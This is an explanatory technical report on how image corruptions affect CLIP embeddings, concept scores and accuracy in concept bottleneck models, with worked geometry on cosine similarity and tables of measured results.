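# Embedding stability and feature stability in neural encoders under input corruption

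## Encoders, features and the classifiers that read them

A neural encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Classifiers work from the embedding instead of the pixels. The embedding is a vector, or arrow, in a space with one dimension for each number, and noise, blur or fog in the photograph moves the arrow. Embedding stability is how closely the arrow keeps its original direction. Feature stability is how well the particular quantities that a classifier reads from the embedding keep their values and their order. The two do not always rise and fall together, so a classifier can lose the evidence it relies on even when the embedding's direction changes only moderately.

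### From an image to a decision

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, used an image classifier with three stages. An encoder with about 86 million parameters turns a photograph, for example of a cockatoo, into an embedding of 512 numbers. A second layer uses the embedding to compute between 2,048 and 4,589 features, depending on the model, each of which scores the image for one visual concept. The final layer, the classifier head, combines the features into a score for each of 1,000 classes, and the class with the highest score is the decision. All three stages are frozen, meaning they are not trained further once in use, so damage to the photograph can affect the decision only by changing the embedding.

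The head is usually linear. If the features have the values a₁ to a_K, the score for class c is

s_c = W_c1 a₁ + W_c2 a₂ + … + W_cK a_K + b_c

where training sets the weights W and the offset b_c. Each feature contributes its value times its weight. A feature with a large weight for "cockatoo" can swing that class on its own, while a feature with weights near zero can change a great deal and leave the decision alone.

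Researchers also attach linear classifiers to networks purely as measuring instruments. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the class from one layer's output while the network stays fixed. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. It fell because later layers rearrange the information they receive so that a weighted sum can pick it out, even though they cannot add information about the image. A probe therefore measures what a linear head could use, which may be much less than what the layer's output contains.

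### What counts as a feature

The word "feature" has no agreed meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, from single neurons to components of whole circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In what follows, a feature is one quantity read from a representation, and its activation is the value it takes on one input.

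Most features fit the same formula. Write x for the embedding, or for the output of some earlier layer. The activation is then

a = w·x + b

Here w is a vector of weights that picks out a direction, b is a constant called the bias, and w·x is the dot product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. The activation is high when x reaches far along the direction w. Many features also have a threshold, most often the ReLU function, which replaces every negative value by zero:

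a = max(0, w·x + b)

A thresholded feature is active when this value is above zero. Below the threshold it outputs zero, no matter how close it was to activating. Neurons, concept directions and sparse autoencoder units differ mainly in where w comes from.

For a neuron in the embedding, w has a single one and zeros elsewhere, so the activation is one of the numbers in the embedding. Neurons are often hard to interpret. In CLIP, a vision-language model described below, a single neuron may respond to things as unrelated as cellphones and rulers, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so they have to spread each feature over a combination of neurons.

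A concept direction starts from examples a person has chosen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected images of striped things and a set of random images, ran both through a network, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of vectors apart. The concept direction, w, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped examples. Because the procedure returns a direction even for a meaningless set of images, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with fresh random images and kept only concepts that gave consistent results. *α-TCAV* (2026) uses the same definition and treats the direction as a random vector, since a different sample of examples would produce a slightly different one.

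A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds directions without anyone naming a concept. It is a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. In the basic version, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, set out alongside two variants, the steps are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

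x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the w of one unit, and z holds the activations. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalising the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values, so whether a unit is active depends on the other units' projections as well as its own. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses an SAE for CLIP embeddings with 30,000 units, of which 64 are active on any one image.

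SAE units differ from individual neurons. In a language model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared a random subset of SAE features with every neuron in the preceding layers, and for 82% of them even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. For CLIP, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* scores each unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, with a maximum of 1. The best raw neuron scored 0.01 in every layer examined. The best unit of a TopK-type SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the SAE had no more units than the layer had neurons. These scores are for the best unit in each layer, so they are weak evidence about a typical one.

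### Classifiers built on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier whose head reads only the scores of named or visual concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)), where x is now the image, g maps the image to concept scores, and f maps the scores to a prediction. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best bird model had an error of 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, but a person could inspect its concept scores, correct a wrong one, and see the prediction change.

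The original design needs training images with concept labels, which are expensive, but newer versions don't. In the "label-free" kind described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model proposes the concepts, a concept layer on top of a frozen encoder learns to score them, and a linear head predicts the class from the standardised scores. Each score is standardised by subtracting the concept's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation, both measured on clean training images. The same paper warns of leakage, in which concept scores can carry extra information about the class, and the head may rely on that information instead of on the concepts.

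A linear head can also take SAE units as input. Olson and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features from the image encoder DINOv2, and it reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the 83.2% of a classifier trained on the original embeddings. ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs for such tests, usually with 1,000 classes.

### Cosine similarity and CLIP

The usual measure of embedding stability is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

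cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because only direction counts. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1.

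Much of the evidence on corrupted embeddings comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that researchers still widely use as a frozen encoder. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. A picture of a zebra therefore has a higher cosine similarity with "a photo of a zebra" than with sentences about other animals.

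This allows a classifier to be built from words alone. The text encoder embeds one sentence per class, and each class's score is the cosine between its sentence embedding and the image embedding, times a constant. CLIP scales all its embeddings to length 1, so the cosine is a dot product. As Radford and colleagues point out, the result is an ordinary linear head with no bias, whose weights come from text instead of labelled images. This classifier reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Using concept names instead of class names gives concept directions, and two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested get their concept scores this way.

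### Corruption, attack and natural shift

A corruption is a degradation of the input that isn't designed to fool the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions in all.

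Severity levels rank corruption within a single type, so level 5 of one type can be far milder than level 5 of another. Zhang and colleagues measured how much ImageNet-C images differ from the originals using peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher value means less damage to the pixels. JPEG compression at severity 5 scored 24.7 decibels, about the same as Gaussian noise at severity 1 (24.5). Hendrycks and Dietterich allowed for such differences by adding up a classifier's errors over the five levels and dividing the total by that of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption.

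ImageNet-C was designed to test networks on corruptions absent from their training data, but blur and compression are common in web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found matching examples in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images. They argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on such data, and they built a replacement with six deliberately artificial distortions. Some of the stability of CLIP's embedding under common corruptions may therefore come from training on similar images. Familiarity does not make the corruptions harmless, and deployed cameras still produce them.

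Adversarial perturbations differ from common corruptions because an attacker searches for the small pixel change that most harms a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over corruptions chosen independently of it, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. An attacker can target the features that a head reads, but fog does not depend on the classifier, so when fog disrupts those features, the explanation has to lie in the encoder and the layers after it.

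In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unmodified photographs from a different source, such as a new round of collection or objects in unusual settings. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguished natural from synthetic shifts and tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Findings about corruption therefore need separate confirmation before anyone applies them to, for example, a hospital with a different scanner. Corruption has a great advantage for studying stability because every corrupted image has a clean version, which a photograph from a new source usually lacks. One can run both versions through the same encoder and compare the two embeddings number by number.

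In this report, the network stays the same and only the input changes, so neuron 17, or a given concept or SAE unit, is the same feature in both measurements. In research on neural networks, "stability" also commonly refers to whether a result survives retraining with a different random seed. Alain and Bengio note that corresponding neurons may have entirely different roles in two separately trained copies of a network, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that a model's embeddings occupied a distinct region of the space for each of 25 random initialisations. Comparing neuron 17 across two such copies would therefore mean very little.

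Zhang and colleagues found that, at corruption severity 5 on ImageNet, CLIP embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with their clean versions, but the strongest concept changed in 82–91% of images, depending on the model. An embedding can therefore keep much of its direction while the features computed from it change order.

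## A measured case: concept models under ten kinds of image corruption

Zhang and colleagues obtained these figures by running every test image through the same frozen classifier twice, once clean and once corrupted, and comparing the embedding, the concept scores and the decision between the two runs. They conclude that the embedding keeps most of its direction and that the damage shows mainly in the concept scores. Their measurements leave little doubt that corruption reorders the concepts. It is less clear that this reordering causes the drop in accuracy, because their results for classifiers without a concept layer suggest that much of the loss would happen anyway.

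### Three concept models on one encoder

All three models use the same encoder, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, and a linear head that Zhang and colleagues trained on clean images only. They differ in the concept layer between the encoder and the head.

DCBM takes its concepts from pictures. As Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, describe the method, a segmentation model finds the regions in about 50 training images per class, the encoder embeds a crop of each region, and a clustering algorithm sorts the crops into groups, usually 2,048 of them. Each group supplies one concept vector c_k. An image with embedding x then gets the score

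a_k = (x·c_k) / ‖c_k‖²

for concept k. Prasse and colleagues use the average of each group as its concept vector. Zhang and colleagues use the most central crop instead, so that every concept corresponds to a real piece of an image. Their version of DCBM also passes the scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers adding up to 1.

The other two models mostly take their concepts from words. On ImageNet, both use the same list of 4,589 concept names. The Label-free model learns a weight vector for each name, while the Post-hoc model uses the name's CLIP text embedding as c_k in the formula above. The concept lists are shorter on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. There, DCBM uses 1,024 image crops, the Label-free model uses 329 names, and the Post-hoc model uses the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues used for their bird classifier. The Post-hoc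 model learns a concept direction for each attribute from birds with and without it.

### The corruptions and the measurements

Four of the ten corruptions come directly from ImageNet-C: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. Zhang and colleagues created the other six to imitate faults in a camera or in transmission. Random pixel dropout imitates dead pixels, and salt-and-pepper noise imitates bit errors. Sparse occlusion scatters small blots over the image like dust or droplets, while patch masking hides one large area. Row and column dropout removes whole scan lines, and structured dropout removes pixels on a regular grid. Each corruption has five severities; patch masking, for example, covers 2% of the image at severity 1 and 30% at severity 5.

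New corruptions need a severity scale, and researchers could get almost any result by choosing a convenient one. Zhang and colleagues set theirs before running any classifier, by measuring how much the corrupted pixels differed from the originals in 500 images per dataset. Their scale matches ImageNet-C's only loosely, and at severity 5 the six new corruptions are often harsher than the four standard ones.

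The measure for the embedding is the cosine similarity between its clean and corrupted versions. The concept layer has three measures. The first is the share of images whose top concept changes. The second is the top-5 overlap, which is the number of concepts on both the clean and corrupted top-five lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Lists that share one concept have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and lists that share two have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. The third is Spearman's rank correlation over all concepts, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The measure for the decision is accuracy on the full test set, which has 50,000 images for ImageNet and 5,794 for CUB.

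### Results at the highest severity

The table gives averages over the ten corruptions at severity 5.

| Model and dataset | Cosine similarity | Top concept changed | Top-5 overlap | Rank correlation | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.41 | 70% | 27% |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 72% | 32% |
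| DCBM, CUB | 0.73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76% | 16% |
| Label-free, CUB | 0.73 | 94% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 0.73 | 89% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 78% | 29% |

All three models have the same cosine similarity on a given dataset because they share an encoder. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. The top-5 overlaps on ImageNet mean that images kept, on average, at most about 1.4 of their five leading concepts.

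Corruption reorders the concepts severely, but in most cases the new order is far from random. A random shuffle of DCBM's 2,048 ImageNet concepts would leave the same one on top in about one image in 2,048, whereas DCBM kept its top concept in about 9% of images. Much of the broad order also survived, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. In the worst case, severity-5 Gaussian noise on CUB, DCBM's concept order was close to random, with a rank correlation of 0.01, and its accuracy was 3%.

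Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. At severity 5, the average cosine similarity was higher, at 0.85, but the top concept still changed in 90–97% of images, depending on the model. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 54–56%.

The corruptions differed widely in their effects, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet at severity 5, Gaussian noise harmed every model the most, leaving accuracies of 5–9%, while patch masking harmed them the least, leaving 47–54%. All ten corruptions came in the same order of harm for all three models. The models build their concepts in different ways but share an encoder, so the most likely explanation is that the harm depends largely on how a corruption changes the embedding. The pattern was less regular on CUB, where noise was again the worst for every model, but the mildest corruption was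 fog for DCBM and structured dropout for the other two.

The table's columns have different units, so a cosine of 0.72 can't be compared directly with a changed top concept in 91% of images. The table therefore doesn't establish that a small disturbance in the embedding grows into a large one in the concept layer. A cosine of 0.72 is hard to judge without knowing how similar the encoder's embeddings of unrelated images are. A change of top concept is a very sensitive measure. With thousands of concepts, the top two can have nearly equal scores, and swapping them counts as much as replacing the first with something irrelevant.

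### Gaussian noise from severity 1 to severity 5

These results for DCBM on ImageNet under increasingly severe Gaussian noise show whether the reordering and the loss of accuracy happen together. The second column is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (lower is worse).

| Severity | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) | Cosine similarity | Top concept changed | Top-5 overlap | Rank correlation | Accuracy |
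|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 1 | 24.5 | 0.86 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.66 | 54% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 0.82 | 81% | 0.17 | 0.57 | 45% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 0.75 | 92% | 0.06 | 0.41 | 30% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 0.66 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.26 | 15% |
| 5 | 13.4 | 0.59 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.15 | 5% |

Accuracy and the top concept change at different rates as severity increases. Corruption at severity 1 changes the top concept in 73% of images and lowers accuracy by 16 points. Between severities 3 and 5, accuracy falls by another 25 points, but the share of images with a changed top concept can rise by only 8 points because it is already close to its maximum. Cosine similarity and rank correlation, which can still fall, follow accuracy more closely over that range.

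Under severity-1 noise, the Label-free model's top concept changed in 58% of images, compared with 73% for DCBM, yet its accuracy fell by almost as much (about 14 points). At severity 5, each model had lost about 65 points.

Cosine similarity does not determine accuracy either, even combined with how often the top concept changes. For DCBM on ImageNet, severity-3 Gaussian noise, severity-5 fog and severity-5 sparse occlusion all gave an average cosine of 0.75 and changed the top concept in 89–92% of images. Accuracy was 30%, 28% and 38% respectively, a range of about ten points.

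### Classifiers without a concept layer

If the concept layer were responsible for most of the lost accuracy, a classifier without one should lose much less. Zhang and colleagues tested two such classifiers on the same embeddings: a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP, which is built from class names alone. The next table averages over the ten corruptions at severity 3, so its accuracies are higher than those at severity 5. Each loss is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy on corrupted images.

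| Classifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Points lost | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% | 35.1% | 40.7 |
| Label-free | 75.5% | 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% | 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% | 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% | 50.8% | 26.9 |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4% | 59.1% | 22.3 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 50.7% | 17.6 | 55.4% | 41.0% | 14.4 |

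On ImageNet, the linear probe, which has no concepts to reorder, lost 23.0 points, slightly more than the Label-free and Post-hoc models and only 1.7 points less than DCBM. The probe started from a higher accuracy and kept a slightly larger share of it, 71% against 65–70% for the concept models. By either measure, one would expect almost all of the concept models' ImageNet loss from any linear classifier trained on clean CLIP embeddings.

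On CUB, the probe again lost about 22 points, but the Post-hoc model lost 27, the Label-free model 35 and DCBM 41. A little over half of DCBM's loss matches the probe's, and the other 18 points need an explanation that involves the concept layer or the head trained on it. Accuracy on clean images gives little indication of this extra loss. With a larger version of CLIP, Prasse and colleagues found that DCBM was within about 6 points of a linear probe on all five of their benchmark datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gap on CUB was also about 6 points on clean images, but it grew to 24 under corruption.

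Zero-shot CLIP overtakes some of the trained models under corruption. On CUB, it is 20 points behind DCBM on clean images but 6 points ahead on corrupted ones, possibly because its weights come from text and so cannot have adapted to fine details of the clean training photographs that corruption removes. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the linear probe, which does learn from those photographs, remains the most accurate classifier throughout.

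*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check, using corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a larger CLIP encoder with extra training against adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the linear probe fell by 9 points, from 93.3% to 84.1%, while three concept models fell by 6.5, 9.9 and 14.0. On CIFAR-100 the probe fell by 11.4 points and the concept models by 11.5 to 16.2. Adding a concept layer made the loss somewhat larger in most cases and smaller in one, a model whose concept vectors had been optimised for accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP lost 24.5 points on CIFAR-10, so its relative robustness in the other experiment may not be general. Choi and colleagues conclude that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust than direct ones. A change in what a picture shows can reduce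 their accuracy far more than corruption does. On Waterbirds, a test that changes the background behind a bird, for example from water to land, the linear probe fell from 97.4% to 54.1% and the concept models fell from about 98–99% to 32–46%. But the result depends on the dataset, since all three concept models lost less than the probe on Metashift, another test of this kind.

### What a linear concept layer can and cannot do

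The similarity between the probe and the concept models has a simple mathematical explanation. In the Label-free and Post-hoc models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, a_k = w_k·x. If μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation that standardise it, the score for class c is

s_c = W_c1 (w_1·x − μ_1)/σ_1 + … + W_cK (w_K·x − μ_K)/σ_K + b_c

Every step is linear apart from added constants, so the terms can be collected into

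s_c = v_c·x + b′_c

where v_c is the sum of the vectors w_k, each multiplied by W_ck/σ_k, and b′_c gathers up the constants. This is the formula of a linear probe. Choi and colleagues write their concept models in the same collapsed form. The Koh and colleagues design is exempt, since a whole network computes the concepts there.

Now let corruption move the embedding from x to x′. The score for class c changes by

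v_c·(x′ − x)

and the order of the concepts does not appear anywhere in the expression. In these two models, then, reordering is not a separate step that happens after the embedding has moved and does further damage. The movement of the embedding produces both the new concept order and the new class scores. What the concept layer and the head do control is v_c, which determines how strongly a given movement affects each class.

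Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, and they showed that the concepts themselves can matter little to accuracy. When they replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, linear concept models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they put a ReLU inside the concept layer, so that it no longer collapsed into a single linear step, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. They used clean images, but the algebra also applies to corrupted ones.

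*VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that when a linear head is trained on a concept layer with random weights, its expected error in imitating any given linear classifier on the embedding falls steadily as concepts are added. The error reaches zero once there are at least as many concepts as embedding dimensions. On ImageNet, the Label-free and Post-hoc models have 4,589 concepts for a 512-dimensional embedding, so their concept layers can in principle pass on everything a linear probe could use. On CUB, they have 329 and 112 concepts respectively, so some directions in the embedding never reach the head.

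DCBM is nearly linear on ImageNet despite its softmax, because the 2,048 scores entering the softmax are nearly equal and a softmax is close to linear over a narrow range. DCBM's rankings are especially unstable because the standardisation after the softmax divides by very small standard deviations.

A concept model that can imitate the probe will not necessarily do so. Training pushes most weights in the head towards zero to keep explanations short, and only about 1% of the weights in the Label-free and Post-hoc heads are non-zero. With 4,589 concepts, that is roughly 46 non-zero weights per class. The vectors v_c in a concept model can therefore differ considerably from the probe's, and the same movement of the embedding can harm one model more than another. This evidently made little difference on ImageNet, but it made a large one on CUB.

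There is direct evidence that part of the CUB loss can be avoided without changing the encoder. When Zhang and colleagues retrained DCBM's head on the quarter of its concepts that moved least under corruption, accuracy on corrupted CUB images rose by 9.5 points, although the embeddings were the same. Prasse and colleagues found that the choice of concepts also mattered when artistic style changed. They tested ImageNet classifiers that shared one CLIP encoder on paintings, embroidery and other renditions of the same objects. Error rates rose by 22–27 points for three versions of DCBM and by 39 points for a model with concepts from a sparse autoencoder.

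The probe's loss of 22 or 23 points can't all be attributed to information that the encoder destroyed, because the probe also learned its weights from clean images. If corruption shifts the embeddings but keeps the classes apart, the probe will misclassify many of them even though a differently trained probe could still classify them correctly. The comparison shows that much of the accuracy loss occurs without a concept layer, but it doesn't measure how much class information remains in the corrupted embedding.

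### Re-ranking without a wrong answer

The clearest evidence that concepts can be reordered without much loss of accuracy comes from CIFAR-10. Under severity-1 fog, DCBM's top concept changed in 43% of images and accuracy stayed at 95%. Under severity-2 fog, the top concept changed in 67% of images, and only about a third of the concepts in either the clean or the foggy top five were in both. Accuracy was 93%, about 2 points below its clean level. At severity 5, however, the top concept changed in 94% of images and accuracy fell to 74%.

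An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that "cockatoo" depends on three concepts with a weight of 1 each, and that a clean photograph scores 2.0 for white plumage, 1.9 for a crest and 1.5 for a curved beak. The head adds these values to get a class score of 5.4. Fog changes them to 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. The crest is now the top concept, but the class score only falls to 5.3, so the predicted class is very unlikely to change.

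Zhang and colleagues report two cases from one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo. Motion blur at severity 3 visibly reordered DCBM's concepts, but the model still classified the bird correctly. Random pixel dropout at the same severity also reordered them, and the model classified the bird as "American egret". They infer that reordering is necessary for a wrong answer but not sufficient. The motion blur case supports the claim that it is not sufficient well, but the claim that it is necessary does not follow, because the values can change while their order stays the same. In the invented example, suppose corruption halves all three values, to 1.0, 0.95 and 0.75, while a long neck scores 0.5 both before and after. The four concepts keep their order, but the cockatoo score drops to 2.7. If the long neck has a weight of 6 for "egret", that class scores 3.0 and wins.

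Reordering matters more directly for explanations. Someone who checked DCBM's decisions under severity-2 fog by looking at the top concept would see a different one than without the fog in two images out of three, though almost all of the answers would be as good as before. That is a fault in itself for a model meant to give inspectable reasons, and it would hardly show in accuracy figures.

### Limits of the experiment

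Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their main claims rest on one encoder and two datasets, with CIFAR-10 used only for the stage-by-stage measurements. An encoder trained differently from CLIP might not respond to noise or blur in the same way. All ten corruptions are synthetic and six are new, so nobody yet knows how well the results apply to a camera with a failing sensor or a wet lens. The researchers also used the stability of concept scores as a stand-in for interpretability and did not test whether people find the changed explanations misleading.

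The stage-by-stage statistics are correlational, which is the most important limit on using them to locate where accuracy is lost. Zhang and colleagues observed what happened to the embedding, the concepts and the decision together, and they say that this does not divide the loss between stages. The comparison with the linear probe helps to separate the losses, but only indirectly. The probe lacks a concept layer, but it was also trained differently from the concept models. Its published accuracies are averages over all ten corruptions at severity 3, so they cannot show whether the concept layer adds more damage under noise than under fog, or whether the close agreement on ImageNet lasts up to severity 5. A more direct test would keep the concept layer and head fixed and feed them a mixture of clean and corrupted concept scores, to see which changes alter the decision.

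## Why a high cosine similarity can hide a lost feature

Cosine similarity reduces two 512-number embeddings to a single value, so very different changes to an embedding can give the same result. On ImageNet, the average of 0.72 under the harshest corruption is less reassuring than it looks, because an embedding can keep that cosine while some of its features drop to zero. Part of the 0.72 would also remain even if the two images were unrelated, since CLIP's embeddings of unrelated photographs have a cosine well above zero.

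### How far an embedding can move

As before, x is the clean embedding and x′ the corrupted one. Both have length 1 in CLIP, so their cosine is c = x·x′. The displacement between them has the squared length

‖x′ − x‖² = ‖x′‖² + ‖x‖² − 2 x·x′ = 2 − 2c

and therefore the length √(2 − 2c). That is 0.32 at a cosine of 0.95 and 0.75 at 0.72. Because of the square root, a small drop in cosine means a sizeable movement: at a cosine of 0.99, the embedding has already moved by 0.14. (In their paper on CLIP's geometry, Liang and colleagues write 2 − 2c for the distance itself, but it is the squared distance.)

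Now take a feature with a direction w of length 1. Its bias cancels when one compares the two images, so its value changes by w·(x′ − x). A dot product with a vector of length 1 can't be larger than the length of the other vector, which gives the bound

|change in the feature| ≤ √(2 − 2c)

The bound is proportional to the length of w. A feature reaches the bound when its direction is parallel to the displacement. At a cosine similarity of 0.72, such a feature could fall from 0.37 to −0.37.

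Most features will change much less, because the squared changes across any 512 features at right angles to one another add up to 2 − 2c, which is 0.56 at a cosine c of 0.72. At that same cosine, corruption could spread the total evenly, changing each feature by about 0.033, or concentrate it on one feature, changing that feature by 0.75 and leaving the other 511 exactly as they were.

Another way to write the corrupted embedding separates what the cosine determines from what it leaves open:

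x′ = c x + √(1 − c²) n

Here n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to x, and it represents whatever corruption has added. Taking the dot product with w gives the new value of the feature:

w·x′ = c (w·x) + √(1 − c²) (w·n)

At a cosine of 0.72, every feature keeps 72% of its clean value and gains 0.69 times w·n. If n is unrelated to the feature, w·n is close to zero and the feature only shrinks, but if n points partly against w, the feature can vanish or turn negative. The cosine is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the direction of n.

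### Deleting a feature

Suppose that w is a direction for "has a crest" and that a clean photograph of a cockatoo has a value of 0.30 on it. The embedding is then

x = 0.30 w + r

where r is everything else, at right angles to w. The squared lengths add up to 1, so ‖r‖² = 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Now delete the crest entirely, leaving only r. The cosine between the original and what remains is

(x·r) / ‖r‖ = 0.91 / √0.91 = √0.91 = 0.954

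A classifier that recognised cockatoos by this feature alone would have no evidence left, yet the embedding has turned by only about 17 degrees.

Deleting a feature with value p leaves a cosine similarity of √(1 − p²), the highest possible when that feature is reduced to zero. A cosine similarity of c is therefore compatible with the complete loss of any single feature whose clean value was √(1 − c²) or less.

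| Cosine | Angle | Length of the displacement | Largest feature value that could vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.85 | 32° | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.72 | 44° | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.59 | 54° | 0.91 | 0.81 |

A value of 0.30 is large for one feature. If a unit-length embedding were spread evenly over 512 orthogonal directions, its component along each would be about 0.044, and deleting one would leave a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. A high cosine similarity can also hide several smaller losses. Deleting ten mutually orthogonal features with components of 0.10 each leaves a cosine similarity of 0.949.

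An embedding can also change a lot without harming the decision. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rewrote CLIP's image embeddings as combinations of a few concepts from a vocabulary of 15,000 one-word and two-word terms. The rewritten embeddings had a low cosine similarity with the originals but were nearly as accurate when CLIP classified images from class names alone. The researchers attribute the low similarity to the loss of content unrelated to what the images mean. If they are right, the similarity fell because of changes in directions that barely affect the class scores.

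Uncorrupted pictures of cats and dogs show how small a part of the embedding the class can occupy. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, used the same version of CLIP as Zhang and colleagues to compare the cosines of same-class pairs with those of cat–dog pairs. The two ranges overlapped heavily, so a photograph of a cat can easily be closer to one of a dog than to one of another cat. But CLIP still classified 99.6% of the images correctly from the class names, and searching for images with a text gave a retrieval score of 99.3 out of 100, compared with 87.1 for searching with another image.

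Herzog and Wang explain that two photographs can share much besides the animal, such as the background or style, and the cosine between whole embeddings includes all of it. DINOv2, which learned from images without text, scored 81.8 in the image search, so the overlap is unlikely to be a defect of CLIP's training. A corrupted image's high cosine with its clean version may therefore come mostly from content unrelated to the class.

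### When the decision cannot change

The same bound can provide a guarantee. Write v_A and v_B for the vectors with which a linear head scores classes A and B, and suppose that A wins on the clean image by a margin m. Corruption changes the margin by (v_A − v_B)·(x′ − x), which can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If

m > ‖v_A − v_B‖ √(2 − 2c)

then A still beats B on the corrupted image, and if this holds for every other class, the decision can't change. Dividing both sides by ‖v_A − v_B‖ makes the geometry clearer. The left side becomes the distance from the embedding to the boundary between A and B, and an embedding that moves less than this distance cannot cross the boundary. The guarantee requires embeddings of length 1. Where a head reads unscaled embeddings, corruption can also change their length, which the cosine doesn't register at all.

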